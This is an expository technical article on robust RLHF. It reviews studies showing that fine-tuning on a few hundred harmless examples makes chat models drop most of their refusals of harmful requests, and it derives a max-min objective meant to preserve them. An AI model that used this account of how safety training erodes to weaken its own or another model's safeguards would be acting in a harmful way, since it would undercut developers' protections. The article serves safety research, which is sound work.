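# Robust reinforcement learning from human feedback under later fine-tuning

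## RLHF, later fine-tuning and the meaning of reward stability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its answers. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring function rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers use RLHF to make chat models helpful, give them a certain tone and make them refuse dangerous requests. The resulting model is often trained further, which is called fine-tuning. A company may fine-tune it on customer-service transcripts, for example, or a researcher on mathematics problems. This can weaken behaviour that the RLHF stage rewarded, even when the new data are harmless. Robust RLHF tries to prevent that loss by changing the RLHF stage itself so that its results survive later fine-tuning by others.

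Three models matter here. In the notation of Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, they form a chain:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \;\to\; \pi_\theta \;\to\; Q$$

The setting involves three *policies*, where a policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before RLHF. RLHF turns it into the base policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. Fine-tuning the base policy on a later task produces the downstream policy $Q$. "Base" here means the model that downstream users build on, although "base model" usually means one that has only been pretrained on raw text.

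Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses by raising the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers normally run SFT before RLHF, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already follows instructions, and downstream users often run it again to get $Q$. Many of these users use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them.

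### The reward and the RLHF objective

Few people could write down a rule that scores helpfulness, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF in its standard form therefore starts from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and a *reward model*, usually a language model with a single number as its output, learns to predict the picks. The usual assumption, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out in their statistical survey, is the Bradley-Terry model:

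$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one response scores 1 higher than the other, the model predicts that annotators will prefer it about 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. A learned reward of 0.7 therefore means little by itself, but a fall in average reward over the same prompts is meaningful.

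In practice, the reward doesn't always come from a learned reward model. Sabbaghi and colleagues use one for harmless prompts, but they score responses to harmful prompts with two existing harm classifiers, and in their mathematics experiments the reward mostly comes from checking the final answer. The mathematics below requires only a number $r(x,y)$ for each response.

Given such a number, the RLHF objective is

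$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; R(\pi_\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R(\pi_\theta)$ is the expected reward, the average of $r(x,y)$ over prompts and the policy's own responses. The right-hand term, also averaged over prompts, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained only to maximize the score can exploit the reward model's errors and get high scores for bad text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this penalty as still the most popular way to restrain RLHF, though many recipes for training reasoning models now omit it.

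### KL divergence, per response and per token

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For the downstream and base policies on a single prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_y Q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Suppose that only two responses to a dangerous request are possible, refusing and complying. The base policy refuses with probability 0.9. After fine-tuning, the downstream policy refuses with probability 0.6. Then

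$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx -0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311 \text{ nats}$$

Swapping the two policies changes the answer to about 0.226 nats. KL divergence is therefore not strictly a distance, although people in the field call it one, and any claim about it has to specify the direction. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If $Q$ gives any probability to a response that $\pi_\theta$ never produces, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ is infinite.

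A response is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of its token probabilities. The log probabilities therefore add, and the KL divergence for whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token. Dividing this sum by the response length gives the *per-token KL*. A per-token KL of 0.3 nats over a 200-token response comes to roughly 60 nats for the whole response. If a policy is restricted to a subset of its responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged, its KL divergence from the old policy is $-\log p$ nats, where $p$ is the subset's old probability. A divergence of 0.3 nats is enough to remove responses that made up about a quarter of the old probability. A divergence of 60 nats is enough to remove everything except a set of responses that the old policy would have produced about once in $10^{26}$ tries.

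Published work can blur the distinction between whole-response KL and per-token KL. Sabbaghi and colleagues define their distance between policies on whole responses, but their estimator for the KL penalty divides by response length, and their plots show per-token KL on the horizontal axis. Lambert's example code instead sums over the tokens.

### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

Nobody can compute the expected reward exactly, because the number of possible responses is astronomically large. *Policy gradient* methods estimate the direction in which to change the weights from a sample of the policy's own responses:

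$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the *advantage*, the reward of a response minus a baseline for the policy's typical reward on that prompt. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt does not change the average gradient but makes the estimate much less noisy.

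Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method behind most early large-scale RLHF, gets its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come from each point in the response. The critic is typically another copy of the language model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic and instead compares responses with each other. Sabbaghi and colleagues build their method on GRPO.

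For each prompt, the current policy, temporarily frozen as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a group of $G$ responses (eight in their experiments). If a group of four has rewards 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the mean is 0.65, and subtracting it gives advantages of 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and −0.55. Every token in a response gets the advantage of the whole response. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but Sabbaghi and colleagues omit this step because it inflates tiny differences when all responses to a prompt score nearly alike. Lambert points out that omitting it also gives less weight to prompts on which only a few responses succeed, which may be the ones worth learning from.

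Training now takes one or more gradient steps on this group, and after the first step the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. A probability ratio corrects for the mismatch,

$$u_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

for token $t$ of response $i$. Both PPO and GRPO *clip* the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. In the remaining cases the update goes through as normal, so a token that has drifted the wrong way can still come back. Each response then contributes the average, over its tokens, of the smaller of the unclipped and the clipped term:

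$$S_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big\{u_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(u_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big\}$$

The full objective averages these contributions over the group and over prompts, and subtracts the KL penalty directly:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{S_1 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in a single round of updates, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is itself updated during training. The KL penalty instead discourages total drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed.

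### Reward stability

Neither restraint concerns $Q$. The usual KL penalty measures distance from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model that RLHF started from, but whether the rewarded behaviour lasts depends on the policies produced after RLHF ends. Two base policies can be equally far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and earn the same average reward, yet one can lose far more of that reward under later fine-tuning. *Reward stability* is how little the original expected reward falls when later fine-tuning changes the base policy. There are at least three ways to measure it, and they can give conflicting results.

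The most direct is the **drop after a given run**. Fix a fine-tuning recipe (the data, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data), run it, and compute

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)]$$

on the original prompts with the original reward. This is what a downstream user would care about, but it holds for that recipe only. A small drop can also have a dull explanation, namely that the model hardly learned the new task, so the number needs a measure of downstream performance beside it. And a policy that was bad to begin with has little to lose.

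The **reward-KL curve** is meant to avoid relying on a single fine-tuning recipe. One fine-tunes the same base policy in many ways, or saves checkpoints along a run, and plots the original reward of each resulting $Q$ against its KL divergence from $\pi_\theta$. A flat curve means a stable policy. Sabbaghi and colleagues use plots of this kind throughout, with per-token KL. If KL divergence determined how much a model loses, the curve would describe the base policy alone, but the evidence for this is mixed. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the loss of old abilities closely follows the KL divergence, whichever training method produced it. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. For language models it explained 71%, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to noise in the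 estimates. (Lambert's textbook gives only the 96%.) *Retaining by Doing* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across several models, methods and datasets, so a straight line in KL would account for about 27% of the variance. Pooling different models probably explains part of the gap, since all the language-model runs in *RL's Razor* start from a single model. But Chen and colleagues also compared two variants of SFT and found that the larger KL did not always go with more forgetting.

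This is not very surprising, because a model that fine-tuning has taught to refuse in different words may have moved far in KL without losing any reward. The two studies also measure something slightly different from a reward-KL curve as defined here. They measure forgetting as a fall in accuracy on other tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues compute the KL on prompts from the new task, in the direction $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,Q)$. A reward-KL curve seems informative about a base policy when it is drawn from varied fine-tuning runs, and much less so when the runs all use one recipe.

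The **robust reward** needs no fine-tuning run at all. Take every policy whose average KL divergence from the base policy is at most some radius $\rho$, the *KL ball*, and ask for the lowest expected reward among them:

$$\inf_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big] \le \rho$$

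If refusing earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0, the earlier policy that refuses with probability 0.9 has an expected reward of 0.9. With a radius of 0.311 nats, the worst policy in the ball is the one computed earlier, which refuses with probability 0.6, so the robust reward is 0.6. A policy that always gives the same middling answer, with a reward of 0.8, has a lower expected reward before later fine-tuning. But its robust reward is still 0.8, because every policy at a finite KL divergence from it gives that same answer. (Real language models give at least a little probability to nearly everything, so this guarantee never applies to them.) Ordinary RLHF would favor the first policy, while the max-min approach, which trains the base policy to maximize the robust reward, would favor the second at this radius.

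No fine-tuning run that stays in the ball can end below the robust reward, provided that KL is measured over whole responses, with the same prompts and direction as in the ball's definition. Plotted against $\rho$, the robust reward is the lower edge of all possible reward-KL curves. The guarantee covers every policy in the ball, but the worst of them may be one that no sensible dataset would produce. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on whether real fine-tuning stays within a ball small enough for the minimum reward to be tolerable. Downstream reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty towards $\pi_\theta$, which explicitly discourages drift. In SFT, any limit on drift is indirect and comes from low learning rates, early stopping or LoRA.

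All three measures keep the reward function $r$ fixed and let only the policy change, so reward stability does not imply that the reward was good. If the reward model overrated long-winded answers during RLHF, a perfectly stable policy will keep giving them after every later round of fine-tuning.

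## What ordinary fine-tuning does to an RLHF-trained model

Most of the evidence on later fine-tuning concerns one behaviour, refusing dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that harmless data can weaken this behaviour. Llama-2 chat models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) looked at GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and proposed an explanation. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) summarizes that explanation as follows: alignment mainly affects the first tokens of the response.

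A response that opens with "I can't help" almost always continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" almost always continues as compliance. Alpaca and GSM8K consist almost entirely of questions with direct answers, so fine-tuning on them trains the model to start answering at once. If that habit carries over to dangerous requests, a small change in the probabilities of a few opening tokens turns refusals into compliance, even when the model has otherwise changed little. (People can also remove safeguards deliberately, by training on harmful answers, but that is a different and harder problem.)

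### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little harmless data it takes to weaken a model's safety training. They started from two open-weight chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and made two safer variants of each by training on 256 or about 10,000 safety examples, mainly harmful requests paired with refusals. Then they fine-tuned all of these models on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, a similar dataset. The smallest run made five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20, or 25 weight updates. They tested the fine-tuned models on harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the answers were unsafe.

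The table shows their results, in percent, for the two original chat models on Alpaca. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores 25.

| Model and method | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
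| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Some of these runs are not good examples of ordinary fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama scored only 3 points above guessing on MMLU, and nobody would deploy such a model. The runs where the model kept most of its general ability but stopped refusing many requests are more informative. After 100 examples, Qwen lost under 5 points on MMLU, while its unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64%. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, Llama lost about 3 points on MMLU and gave unsafe answers to 45% of the requests.

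Extra safety training before fine-tuning helped surprisingly little, and a perfect refusal rate beforehand was evidently a poor predictor of the rate afterwards. Each model had two safer variants, trained on 256 and 10,000 safety examples, and all four started with no unsafe answers. After all their weights were fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama variants gave unsafe answers 85.7% and 59.6% of the time, and the Qwen variants 72.4% and 67.5%. Three of these four rates are higher than the original chat models' rates after the same fine-tuning.

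Guo and colleagues' comparison gives only limited support to their conclusion that safety is much more fragile than other trained abilities. They trained the models on science questions (SciQ) or questions about news articles (MUSE-News), then fine-tuned them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's SciQ accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller drop than in refusals. But Llama had scored 92.6% before any SciQ training, so it had no newly trained ability to lose. In three of the four combinations of model and task, the final score was lower than before the task training. The exception was Qwen on MUSE-News, which gained 7.3 points from training and kept 5.8 of them. The fragility may therefore not be specific to safety, although safety showed the largest loss.

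Guo and colleagues limit their scope to models aligned by SFT or by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They did not apply RLHF with PPO or GRPO to any of these models in the experiment, and they note that reinforcement learning might produce a different degree of resilience.

### Conflicting gradients or general drift

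One explanation for the damage is that a few harmless-looking training examples cause all of it. These examples could undo the safety training if their gradients, the directions in which they would move the weights, resemble those of harmful examples. Filtering them out would then solve the problem.

Guo and colleagues tested this *gradient conflict* hypothesis on Llama. They used a method from earlier work to compute the cosine similarity between each Alpaca example's gradient and a reference gradient from harmful data, then fine-tuned on the 100 examples with the lowest similarity. After this, 52.7% of the original chat model's answers were unsafe, compared with 76.2% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The rates were 54.2% and 83.0% for the variant with 256 safety examples, and 54.6% and 63.4% for the one with 10,000. A second selection method gave smaller reductions for the first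 two models, and for the third its low-conflict examples led to more unsafe answers than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

Some of the differences may be noise. Each result averages only two random seeds, and Guo and colleagues report both 59.6% and 63.4% for what appears to be the same condition (100 random examples, the variant with 10,000 safety examples). Still, careful selection seems to avoid up to about a third of the damage, which is useful, but the model gives unsafe answers more than half the time. The selected examples are also low-conflict only relative to the rest of Alpaca, as measured at the start of training, so they may still have some conflict, and their gradients can change as the weights are updated.

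If the cause is mostly general drift, we still need to explain why drift affects refusals so strongly. Guo and colleagues propose a failure of *routing*, in which the fine-tuned model still recognizes dangerous requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the probabilities of responses change when the weights change slightly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers.

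The rise may be a result of rarer refusals rather than their cause, though. Guo and colleagues estimate the matrix from gradients of the log probability of a fixed refusal text. When a model gives that text a probability near 1, the gradients are almost zero, and they grow as the refusal becomes less likely. Any intervention that made refusals rarer could therefore produce a similar rise.

Another experiment copied internal activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the response begins. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal tokens over compliance tokens. A figure this high is almost guaranteed, because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from that state. Copying from earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative and suggests that the difference builds up late in the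 network.

Recovery experiments are better evidence that the knowledge survives. Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even without further training, starting the response with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama variant with 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the one with 256. This is consistent with the idea that much of the change affects the first few tokens of the response. However, a model that had learned to apologize and refuse indiscriminately would also pass these tests, and the tests of general ability that Guo and colleagues ran after recovery would not detect refusals of harmless requests.

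### An argument that the damage is inevitable

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, go further. They argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even if its gradient has no conflict with safety at the start, because the path of the weights bends. Their measure of a skill such as refusal is the average log probability that the model gives to ideal responses. They assume that the aligned model, with weights $\theta^*$, already reproduces the ideal distribution exactly. The loss of skill after a weight change $\Delta\theta$ is then a KL divergence on the prompts that matter for safety, and for small changes

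$$\Delta u = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for those prompts. Eigenvectors of $F$ with large eigenvalues are *sensitive directions*, in which a small step changes the responses a lot. If there are few of them, a random step of length $\eta$ in a model with $n$ weights should do almost no damage. The expected loss is about $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/2n$, and $n$ is in the billions.

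Real fine-tuning steps are not random. The *alignment instability condition* specifies when they become dangerous. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, $\nabla g$ the matrix of its derivatives (the curvature of that loss), and $P$ the projection onto the $d$ most sensitive directions. The condition has three parts:

1. The top $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the remaining ones add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
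2. The gradient starts out nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions, $\|F^{1/2}P\,\nabla g\,g\| \ge \gamma$, with $\gamma$ above zero.

With gradient descent in infinitely small steps, the weights after time $t$ are

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^3)$$

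The first term contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions, but the second grows there as $t^2$. The loss of skill is quadratic in the displacement, so it should grow as $\gamma^2t^4/8$. Doubling the training time would multiply it by 16, which could make a smooth process look like a sudden failure.

Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable", but this follows only if the third part of the condition holds, which amounts to assuming that the path curves toward the sensitive directions. They did not measure whether this happens in real models, and they describe the second-order calculation as computationally prohibitive. That seems too pessimistic for $\nabla g\,g$, which is a single Hessian-vector product and takes only a few times as much compute as an ordinary gradient. Finding the sensitive directions in a full-size model is harder.

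The proof also has a gap. The quadratic formula for the loss of skill has an error of order $\|\Delta\theta\|^3$, and the displacement grows in proportion to $t$, so the lower bound really reads

$$\Delta u \;\ge\; \tfrac{\gamma^2}{8}\,t^4 - C\,t^3$$

plus smaller corrections. For small $t$ the cubic term is the larger one and the bound is negative, which is no information about a quantity that can't be negative anyway. For large $t$ the expansion is no longer valid. The argument may be repairable. If the initial gradient had no effect at all on the safety-relevant responses to first order, the cubic term would have to vanish, because otherwise the KL divergence would become negative on one side of the starting point. But then other terms of order $t^4$ come in, and these could cancel the one that the theorem relies on. The fourth-power law is therefore a conjecture with a plausible mechanism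 behind it.

The assumption that the aligned model is already optimal is also strong. An appendix replaces it with a local lower bound of the same form, which still rules out a first-order change in the skill. A real RLHF model could have room to improve, in which case some harmless data might make it safer.

Their experiments are compatible with that possibility. They fine-tuned two small models and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate, from 1 to 5, the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests. Training on 100 GSM8K problems with LoRA raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63, but Llama-3.2-3B's score barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10. Training Llama with LoRA on dialogue summaries (the SamSum dataset) also left it at 1.10. Fine-tuning all the weights on harmless data did raise Llama's score, but never above 1.8. So the damage depends heavily on the model and the method, and was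 sometimes negligible.

The experiments support the first part of the condition, since in both models a few eigenvalues of the estimated Fisher matrix are much larger than the rest. Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score, essentially $\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$ with the actual weight change. The score separated dangerous from harmless datasets fairly well when all weights were trained, with one exception, but failed to do so under LoRA. They present it as a way to predict trouble in advance. It requires no safety test, but it can only be computed after fine-tuning, because it uses the resulting weight change.

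None of their experiments tracks the damage over time, but Wang and colleagues did this while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. They defined a danger direction as the weight change that results from training on harmful answers, and measured how far the weights moved along it. At first the weights moved quickly, to about 6 on their scale, while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the score dropped below 1. This acceleration in damage fits loosely with a fourth-power law, but it fits just as well with any threshold, such as the first token flipping from "I" to "Sure" once the probability of "Sure" passes a half. In either case, a short test run can look reassuring when a longer run with the same recipe would not.

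### Whether fine-tuning stays in a KL ball

The max-min approach does not require a theory of why refusals fade, but it assumes that later fine-tuning stays within some KL ball around the base policy. Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this assumption on models trained with reinforcement learning, so their runs are also the most direct evidence here on RLHF-trained models. They used GRPO to train a Mistral chat model and four Qwen2.5 models (3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) for safety. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K without a KL penalty, with and without LoRA, at learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $6\times10^{-5}$, for one or two epochs.

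The safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as the policy moved away from the base policy, and the larger models lost less. Most runs ended at a per-token KL of 0.3 or below, and the helpfulness of all five models dropped sharply around that value. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe this drop in one place as the beginning of overfitting and in another as a near collapse, so 0.3 is a rough marker.

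A second experiment used only Mistral but varied more. It covered 48 combinations of full fine-tuning or LoRA (rank 16 or 32), learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, one or two passes, and Alpaca or GSM8K as the data. Most ended between 0.02 and 0.3, and beyond 0.3 helpfulness collapsed. Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that one KL ball describes fine-tuning before overfitting, across models and sizes. (Their own method kept a higher safety reward than GRPO across these settings.)

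This is decent evidence that KL drift stays moderate under common recipes, but it comes from a single group, two datasets and two model families. The result is also partly a matter of definition, because Sabbaghi and colleagues set aside the runs that leave the ball on the grounds that those models are no longer generally helpful. A company that wants a model only to sort invoices might not care about general helpfulness, and would use a model from outside the ball. The max-min argument does not apply to such a model, which may still receive occasional dangerous requests.

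KL divergence also doesn't determine how much helpfulness a model loses in fine-tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated one Mistral run on Alpaca with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$. The KL divergence ended slightly higher and the safety reward slightly lower, but helpfulness fell steeply. They take this as a sign that their constraint holds as long as fine-tuning avoids overfitting. Because policies with nearly the same KL divergence can differ this much in helpfulness, a limit of 0.3 can't reliably separate usable models from ruined ones.

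There is little independent evidence for the premise that fine-tuning moves a model only a limited distance. *RL's Razor* found that KL divergence predicts forgetting well, which is a reason to measure drift in KL, but this finding doesn't imply a limit on the drift. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the limit more directly. For a simplified single-layer model, it derives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the reference policy and a policy updated with LoRA, and the bound depends on the rank of the added matrices. The measured divergence rose with rank, as the bound suggests, in short GRPO runs on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. LoRA without any KL penalty also preserved accuracy on reasoning tasks.

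So LoRA probably does limit drift. Its low rank alone can't guarantee this, since even a rank-one matrix can be arbitrarily large, and the learning rate and length of training must matter too. Rottman and colleagues call their results exploratory and ask for larger models and longer runs. Their experiments also use reinforcement learning downstream, while most of the damage described above came from SFT. In the Llama run with LoRA and 5,000 Alpaca examples, the model kept almost all of its MMLU score, so one would expect it to be inside the ball, although Guo and colleagues did not report its KL divergence. Its unsafe answers still rose sevenfold.

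### What an average KL divergence hides

Over a 200-token response, the measured range of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token adds up to between 4 and 60 nats. A short calculation shows how much damage fits into that. Suppose the base policy refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and the downstream policy complies 75% of the time, roughly the level that Llama reached after 100 Alpaca examples. If nothing else changes, so that refusals and compliant answers keep their old wording, the KL divergence for the whole response is

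$$0.25\,\log\frac{0.25}{0.99} + 0.75\,\log\frac{0.75}{0.01} \approx 2.9 \text{ nats}$$

Averaged over 200 tokens, this is about 0.014 nats per token, which is below the measured range. A policy can therefore lose most of its refusals and still look closer to the base policy than nearly all of the 48 runs. The entire 2.9-nat change could be in the first token, and if the 2024 explanation by Qi and colleagues is right, that is roughly where we should expect it.

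Averaging over prompts can hide the change in the same way. Sabbaghi and colleagues deliberately constrain the average over prompts, so that the downstream policy can change a lot on prompts for the new task as long as it stays close overall. This also allows large changes on dangerous prompts. Half of the prompts in their safety training are harmful, so the change above would add 1.45 nats to the average. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, it would add only 0.029 nats.

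The interpretation of the measured range therefore depends heavily on which prompts were averaged, and Sabbaghi and colleagues don't specify them. A per-token KL of 0.1 on GSM8K problems could mean only that the model has adopted the short worked solutions of the training data, while the same value on harmful requests is compatible with a complete loss of refusals. Springer and colleagues make the related point that the loss of safety depends on the divergence on safety-relevant prompts, which may differ greatly from the divergence on the fine-tuning data.

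Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't search for the smallest change that removes refusals, and in the runs by Sabbaghi and colleagues the safety reward declined with distance instead of vanishing at 0.02. Their curves are therefore better evidence about ordinary fine-tuning than the radius is. Measuring KL separately on harmful requests and on the opening tokens would show how much of the drift in those 48 runs was related to refusal.

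## Maximising the worst reward within a KL ball

The robust reward is the lowest expected reward of any policy in the KL ball. It is impossible to find by trying every policy in the ball, and RLHF would need a new search after every weight update. Sabbaghi and colleagues avoid the search by using a result from optimization theory to express the robust reward in terms of the rewards of the base policy's responses.

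Their full problem is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\inf_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]\le\rho$$

This is the RLHF objective with the robust reward in place of the expected reward. The constraint applies to the average over prompts, so a radius of 0.3 nats allows $Q$ to move by 3 nats on a tenth of the prompts if it doesn't move on the others.

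### From the ball to a formula

The derivation concerns only the inner problem, the search for the worst $Q$ around a fixed $\pi_\theta$. It starts by describing $Q$ through its likelihood ratio to the base policy,

$$L(y\mid x) = \frac{Q(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

If $L = 2$, the downstream policy gives a response twice its old probability. An average under $Q$ is an average under $\pi_\theta$ weighted by $L$, so the expected reward is the average of $L\,r$ and the KL divergence is the average of $L\log L$. For each prompt, $L$ must average to 1 under $\pi_\theta$ because the probabilities under $Q$ sum to 1.

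A Lagrangian turns these constraints into prices. A multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ charges for each nat of divergence, and a separate multiplier $\eta(x)$ for each prompt enforces the condition on the average:

$$\mathcal{L}(L,\lambda,\eta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[L\,r + \lambda L\log L + \eta(x)(L-1)\big] - \lambda\rho$$

With the multipliers held fixed, no term links one response to another, so one can choose the best $L$ for each response separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $L$ to zero gives

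$$r + \lambda(\log L + 1) + \eta(x) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L = e^{-r/\lambda}\cdot e^{-1-\eta(x)/\lambda}$$

The second factor is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it can only be the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The worst-case policy is therefore

$$Q^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

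This operation, called an *exponential tilt*, multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows as its reward falls. With $\lambda = 0.2$, if one response scores 0.2 lower than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e \approx 2.7$. The tilt uses the same $\lambda$ for all prompts, so the worst-case policy differs most from the base policy on prompts where the rewards of the base policy's responses vary most, and doesn't differ on prompts where every response scores the same.

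The last step puts $Q^*$ back into the Lagrangian. Since $\log L = -r/\lambda - \log Z(x)$, the divergence multiplied by $\lambda$ equals minus the expected reward under $Q^*$ minus $\lambda\log Z(x)$. Adding the expected reward cancels it, which leaves $-\lambda\log Z(x)$. The average of this over prompts is the *entropic risk objective*:

$$F_\lambda(\pi_\theta) = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big]$$

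The robust reward is then the maximum of $F_\lambda(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\rho$ over $\lambda$. This replaces a search over all policies in the ball with a search over the single number $\lambda$, and computing $F_\lambda$ requires only responses from the base policy and their scores.

### Why the formula is exact

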